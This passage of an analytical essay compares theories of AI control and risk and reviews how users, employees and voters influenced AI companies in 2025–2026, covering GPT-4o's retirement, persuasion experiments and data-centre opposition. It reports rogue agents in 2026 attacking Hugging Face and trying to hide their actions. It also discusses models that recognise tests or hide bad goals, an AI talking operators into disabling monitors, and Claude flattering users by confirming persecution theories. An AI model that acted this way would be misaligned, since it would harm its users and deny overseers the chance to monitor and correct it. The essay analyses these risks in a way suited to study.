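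AI research has moved much faster. In July, Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). His theory helps explain why. A developer that builds a better coding agent can use it the same day, because it needs no regulator's permission, its staff are experts, and it can redesign their work around the agent. So the usual delays are shortest in the industry where faster work could speed up AI progress.

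Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that even self-improving AI could not overcome the external obstacles to building and using it, but they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. By July 2026, Narayanan was stating this condition early in his talk. He said their framework was correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement broke the pattern, though he wasn't very worried about this. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The framework's condition therefore still holds, but developers are spending heavily to build AI that can improve itself.

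Slow adoption also gives no protection against attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital without first reorganising it or retraining its nurses.

### Limits on what AI can reach

The argument about control depends on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may grow indefinitely, but they would stop it from turning into power by limiting what a system can reach and undo. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that power will follow capability, so the outcome depends entirely on the system's goals.

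"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) borrows most of its methods for controlling AI from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system when it crosses a set limit, auditors test it before use, and monitoring systems alert a person when something looks wrong. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, since that person would end up approving actions without checking them, or a rival would gain an advantage by doing without one. It also expects alignment to be a poor defence against misuse, because a marketer and a thief can give a model the same request for a persuasive email. It predicts that market forces will drive most of the work on control, because badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

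The break-ins of 2026 severely tested that prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they focused on the dangers of using AI widely and neglected those of developing and testing it, and that they underestimated how quickly AI's abilities could improve in a single field such as hacking.

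They also think much of the framework has held up. Known methods of control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, so society had time to react. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they expect extra spending on control to achieve more than the same spending on alignment.

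Their diagnosis of the July attack is convincing, since OpenAI had monitors and didn't run them on the tests. But that failure is also a reason not to rely on the market. They explain in their original essay that industries such as steamboats and meatpacking neglected safety because other people bore the cost, until regulators made the companies bear it. OpenAI's testing put Hugging Face at risk in the same way. Liability would fix the incentive, but control would then depend on legislators and courts, as the institutional view would predict.

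The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including the claim that control is sufficient without alignment. Control and alignment are hard to separate in practice. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones, but a supervisor is little use if it shares the other system's aims or if that system can fool it. Kapoor and Narayanan now write that control can keep pace only if companies invest enough in it, which is more cautious than the 2025 guide, where they wrote that it didn't seem "particularly hard".

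Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's allies go further than they do in denying that AI is an actor. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the July agents rogue for much the same reason as California's attorney general, and warn that the word could obstruct the official investigations. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own remedies don't depend on denying that AI systems are actors. Anyone who monitors an agent for attempts to get round a restriction is already treating it as something that pursues aims.

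### Agreement with the institutional view

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the institutional view than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In their account, organisations deploy AI, regulators set the rules, and the results differ between industries and countries. They would agree with Runciman's first forecast, that states and companies will fight over AI, but reject the second, since a tool can't cooperate with anyone. They also reject his claim that people are relatively powerless. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says we have "a lot of collective agency" over how AI changes work and democracy.

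"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) leaves out military AI because it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is a serious gap in a theory of who controls AI. The essay finds no strong reason for countries to race to lower safety standards, since a country that allows careless use mostly harms itself. It compares civilian AI with nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, never had an arms race. The comparison is fair for civilian software such as hospital scheduling, but Washington and Beijing have been competing over chips that can serve both civilian and military purposes, and the Pentagon used the same family of models as civilian users.

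Their writing on government power fits events in 2026 better. In May they gave three signs that a government measure is extraordinary: it restricts something before any harm has occurred, it burdens people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Weeks later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic had all three. They had already cited the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company as a worrying example. They prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by paying experts to find flaws in hospitals' software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. That takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and they doubt that the US government is good at any of these. If they are right, how dangerous AI is will depend heavily on the quality of ordinary government.

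### Telling the views apart

Several observations would favour one view over another.

| Observation | What it would favour | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of a system with all its monitors and barriers in use | Yudkowsky and Soares | OpenAI was not running its monitors on the July tests |
| More capable models behave better, even in tests they can't recognise | The critics of Yudkowsky and Soares | Unclear, because models often recognise tests |
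| AI chooses the research and designs its own successors | The critics of Narayanan and Kapoor on speed | No disclosed system does this |
| Customers abandon developers that control their systems badly | Narayanan and Kapoor on control | Lawsuits and official inquiries are easier to find than lost customers |
| The same model has different effects under different governments or owners | The institutional view | In June a government order cut off two models days after their launch |

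Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is hard to test before a disaster happens, because a system that hid bad goals well would look just like one with good goals until it was strong enough to act. A long run without disaster is therefore weaker evidence against their theory than it would be against most theories. For the same reason, a reader can fairly ask what evidence short of a disaster would change their minds.

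Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that are easier to check. They said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second matters more, because an AI system that could talk its supervisors into anything would make many of the proposed controls useless. Its wording leaves some room for argument. Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to an earlier experiment in which models persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. A better test would measure whether a model can persuade a trained operator to switch off a monitor when the operator would lose their job for doing so.

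## What users, employees and voters have been able to change

Runciman's boldest claim is that "the merely human" will be relatively powerless over AI's future. This could happen if companies and governments ignored what people wanted, or if AI became so persuasive that people came to want whatever its owners preferred. There is now some evidence on both from 2025 and 2026, when users, employees and voters tried to change what AI companies were doing, and researchers tested how far AI can change people's minds.

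### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and without warning removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for more than a year. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users almost immediately. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work. Others felt they had lost a companion, and one user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, said the model had helped them through "some of the darkest periods of my life".

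Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave way within three days. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on for work "was a mistake" and promised to bring GPT-4o back. All paid subscribers soon had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights, though the data can't establish causation. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users thought at the time.

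OpenAI reversed itself quickly because GPT-4o's most committed users could threaten to leave as well as complain, and because bringing back an existing model cost little. Many of those users paid every month, and rival chatbots were easy to try. In the economist Albert Hirschman's terms, leaving a product that gets worse is "exit" and complaining about it is "voice".

The victory was only partial. In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional support could therefore be moved to another model when they most wanted GPT-4o.

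On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave users two weeks rather than "plenty of notice". OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand if it counts free users, who did not regain access when OpenAI restored the model. Even so, 0.1 percent of 800 million people would be 800,000. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. This time, OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

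Programmers could still use an older version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid interface for software developers. But Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI removed the later version, which ChatGPT users knew, from that interface four days after the retirement. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many asked not only for the model back but also for better arrangements for how companies change and retire models.

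OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for another six months because users were attached to it. OpenAI says this attachment also shaped its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had a friendlier style and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Users achieved this by pressuring the company directly, without help from any government. They did not gain a say in how long a model stays available or which model answers them.

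### Conversations that users like too much

OpenAI had reasons to want to retire GPT-4o. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model excessively flattering, and it presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. If users had complete control, some might choose models that were bad for them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, using an automated tool to protect users' privacy. They searched for conversations that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and another, Raymond Douglas, also co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment.

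Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. Claude might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, or talk them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they otherwise wouldn't. Or they might let Claude write their public comment, which might misstate their opinion. Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment under this definition, so it doesn't include people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

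A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have up to 100,000 such cases daily. The risks were greatest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some conversations, Claude told people that their theories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, some saying "it wasn't me".

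These rates measure the potential for harm. The tool analyzed each conversation separately and usually could not determine what the user did next. The problems became more common in user-rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may be because different people were giving ratings.

The most troubling result is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Developers train their models on people's preferences, so a company that gives its customers what they like in the moment may make them less able to judge for themselves. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to someone else. Either way, this harm arises between a person and an AI system, which fits the direct-relations view, and competition for users could make it worse.

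### Fourteen minutes with a persuasive AI

Claude's users in that study mostly sought advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone instructs an AI to change people's minds. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

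| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their scores rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance.

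The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive the conversation was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

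In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either Claude or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to an earlier donation experiment applies here too, since giving away part of an unexpected pound is a mild sacrifice.

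Most of the effect also wore off. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

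Hackenburg and colleagues worry about who would control such persuasion. If rival campaigns relied on the same few models, the developers could favor one side by deciding which positions the models would argue for. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities compete with rich ones. The first possibility supports the institutional view, because whoever supplied the AI would have the advantage even if every campaign had equal access to it.

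### Eight weeks of covert argument

People in these experiments had agreed to spend 15 minutes discussing politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups that used a chatbot for eight weeks. In the first group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

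Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. In standard deviations, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36, about a tenfold difference. The researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because people don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

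A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if a developer did this to nearly every voter. The developer would have to hide it from its own staff and outside testers. The experiment also covered only one policy. A chatbot that raised the subject itself might persuade more people, but more people would presumably notice.

There is little sign of successful AI persuasion outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI models, but finds no evidence that the models have had the effects the experiments would suggest. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning AI's persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than it looks. Influence at work may be a greater concern. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* describes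 an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86 percent of the time, although a coin toss had determined which option it favoured.

So far, people mostly form their own political opinions. If they are powerless over AI, it is because companies and governments don't have to act on what they think.

### Google's employees and the Pentagon

Employees are likely to have more influence than customers, because developers compete hard for researchers and can't easily replace them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

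In the spring of 2026, Google signed an agreement allowing the Pentagon "all lawful uses" of its AI, wording that Anthropic had refused. According to Transformer, the deal surprised Google's AI researchers and enraged some of them. Google had signed it before they could organise against it.

In 2018 Google could give up one contract without much risk to the rest of its business. By the spring of 2026 it had seen the government blacklist a supplier for insisting on limits, and it knew that OpenAI was willing to sell. Employees who wanted Google to refuse were now asking it to take a greater risk than in 2018. Competition between companies and pressure from the state had made the same kind of protest much harder to win, as the institutional view would predict.

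Employees have had the most success when most of them threatened to leave, as at OpenAI in 2023. Warnings from a few people have achieved much less, such as those about monitoring at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. The July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier developers falls between these two cases. Amodei was arguing for a slowdown by September, but he gave other reasons.

### Opposition to data centres

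Voters have had more success, mostly against the data centers that house AI chips. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports the results of polling by Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, which asked American registered voters the same question four times in a year.

| Date | Would oppose a data centre near their home |
|---|---|
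| August 2025 | 42% |
| February 2026 | 51% |
| May 2026 | about 70% |
| August 2026 | 75% |

Other surveys found smaller majorities opposed. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, 65 percent of 3,200 adults opposed a local data centre. In a June poll by Reuters (2026) and Ipsos, 57 percent were opposed, including half of Republicans, and 77 percent worried that AI would make electricity more expensive.

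Many opponents of data centres have organised into local groups. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) cites a count of at least 268 such groups in 37 states, which together claim more than 300,000 people. It also cites Heatmap's estimate that by October 2026, companies had cancelled projects worth more than $260 billion that year. Some of these projects might have failed anyway for lack of money or power, and companies may build others elsewhere, so the total is an upper limit on what the protests stopped.

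### New rules and new speeches

Politicians noticed. Some changed the rules, while others have so far only changed what they say.

TechRadar lists a one-year pause in New York, a freeze in Texas and more than 530 local restrictions or bans on data centres by September. In Maryland, where over three-quarters of voters oppose new data centres, Governor Wes Moore ordered a standard review for projects that need 25 megawatts or more. CBS News notes that his order stops short of the moratoriums some Maryland counties have imposed. Moore also supports ending a tax exemption for data centres.

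Texas is the more surprising case, because its Republican government usually welcomes industry. In June Governor Greg Abbott said at a rally about property taxes that he did not want data centres in rural neighbourhoods. In a later poll, 57 percent of Texans opposed a data centre in their community and 30 percent supported one. Jim Henson, who runs the poll, told CBS News in *New polling on data centers* that even people far from any construction site now have strong opinions about data centres. He thinks the issue has become an outlet for unease about AI and, on the left, for anger at large corporations.

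In July a candidate for governor in Alabama called fears about data centres "bullcrap", but by October he was campaigning for strict regulation. Whether he meant it would become clear only in office. President Trump, by contrast, predicted that towns refusing data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and his administration has told federal agencies to speed up permits.

The elections on November 3 gave Democrats both houses of Congress, but data centres probably explain little of that. An October poll found that support for Democrats had risen since May from 54 to 61 percent among people living near data centres, and from 53 to 55 percent nationwide. But few voters put the issue first. In Wisconsin, 76 percent said in July that the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits, but only 5 percent called them their most important issue, according to The Daily Reporter's *Little doubt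 on where Wisconsin voters stand on data centers* (2026). Inflation and the cost of living came first for 42 percent. In a September poll by The New York Times and Siena University, likely voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on data centres, by 42 to 40 percent.

Voters have changed less about AI itself. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that ended in July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That share had not changed since the spring, while opposition to local data centres had risen by 12 points.

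Congress responded mainly with bills about children. In the spring the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously for the GUARD Act, which would make AI companies check users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. Parents' groups supported it and most technology companies opposed it. Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced the milder CHATBOT Act, which would require parental controls but would not hold a company liable if it had only indirect clues that a user was too young. Bereaved parents thought it catered to the industry. People on both sides told Transformer that they did not expect it to reach a vote and that it was meant to signal concern.

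Voters may also have had some influence on the White House Accord and on the lawsuit against OpenAI by California's elected attorney general, but neither has yet imposed a new legal duty on a developer.

### Why a building is easier to stop than a model

A data centre needs land, water, a grid connection and usually a permit from local officials, who depend on residents' votes. If they refuse the permit, the company can't build there. This gives a town a power over AI companies similar to Washington's power over Nvidia, but on a smaller scale. However, companies don't need the town's permission to release a model, which can reach every resident the same day.

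Local opposition therefore passes the test for ordinary people's influence better than any other case. People had a way to object, used it before construction began, and often won. They won by getting local and state governments to impose restrictions. The officials were following their voters, sometimes after taking the opposite side, and acted against the wishes of the president and some of the richest companies in the world. Without the voters there would have been no restrictions, although a defender of the institutional view can still say that one institution restrained another. These people were not "relatively powerless", at least over where companies build.

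How much they can change about AI is less certain. Holly Buck, whose argument Transformer summarises, thinks a general moratorium on data centres would change where AI is developed, how companies plan and who gets to use the results, but would not halt development. Aaron Regunberg replies that a moratorium is a means to democratic control over AI, and the only leverage people have to force it, because companies are building faster than anyone can write regulations.

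Regunberg is right that the threat to withhold permits gives people bargaining power, but many opponents may not want what he wants. In the New York Times and Siena poll described in TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*, 32 percent named water or the environment as their biggest concern about data centres, 21 percent named the effect on local communities and resources, and only 28 percent named distrust of AI or worries about its regulation. A company that recycled its water, paid for its own power and kept the noise down could win over many of its neighbours without changing its models.
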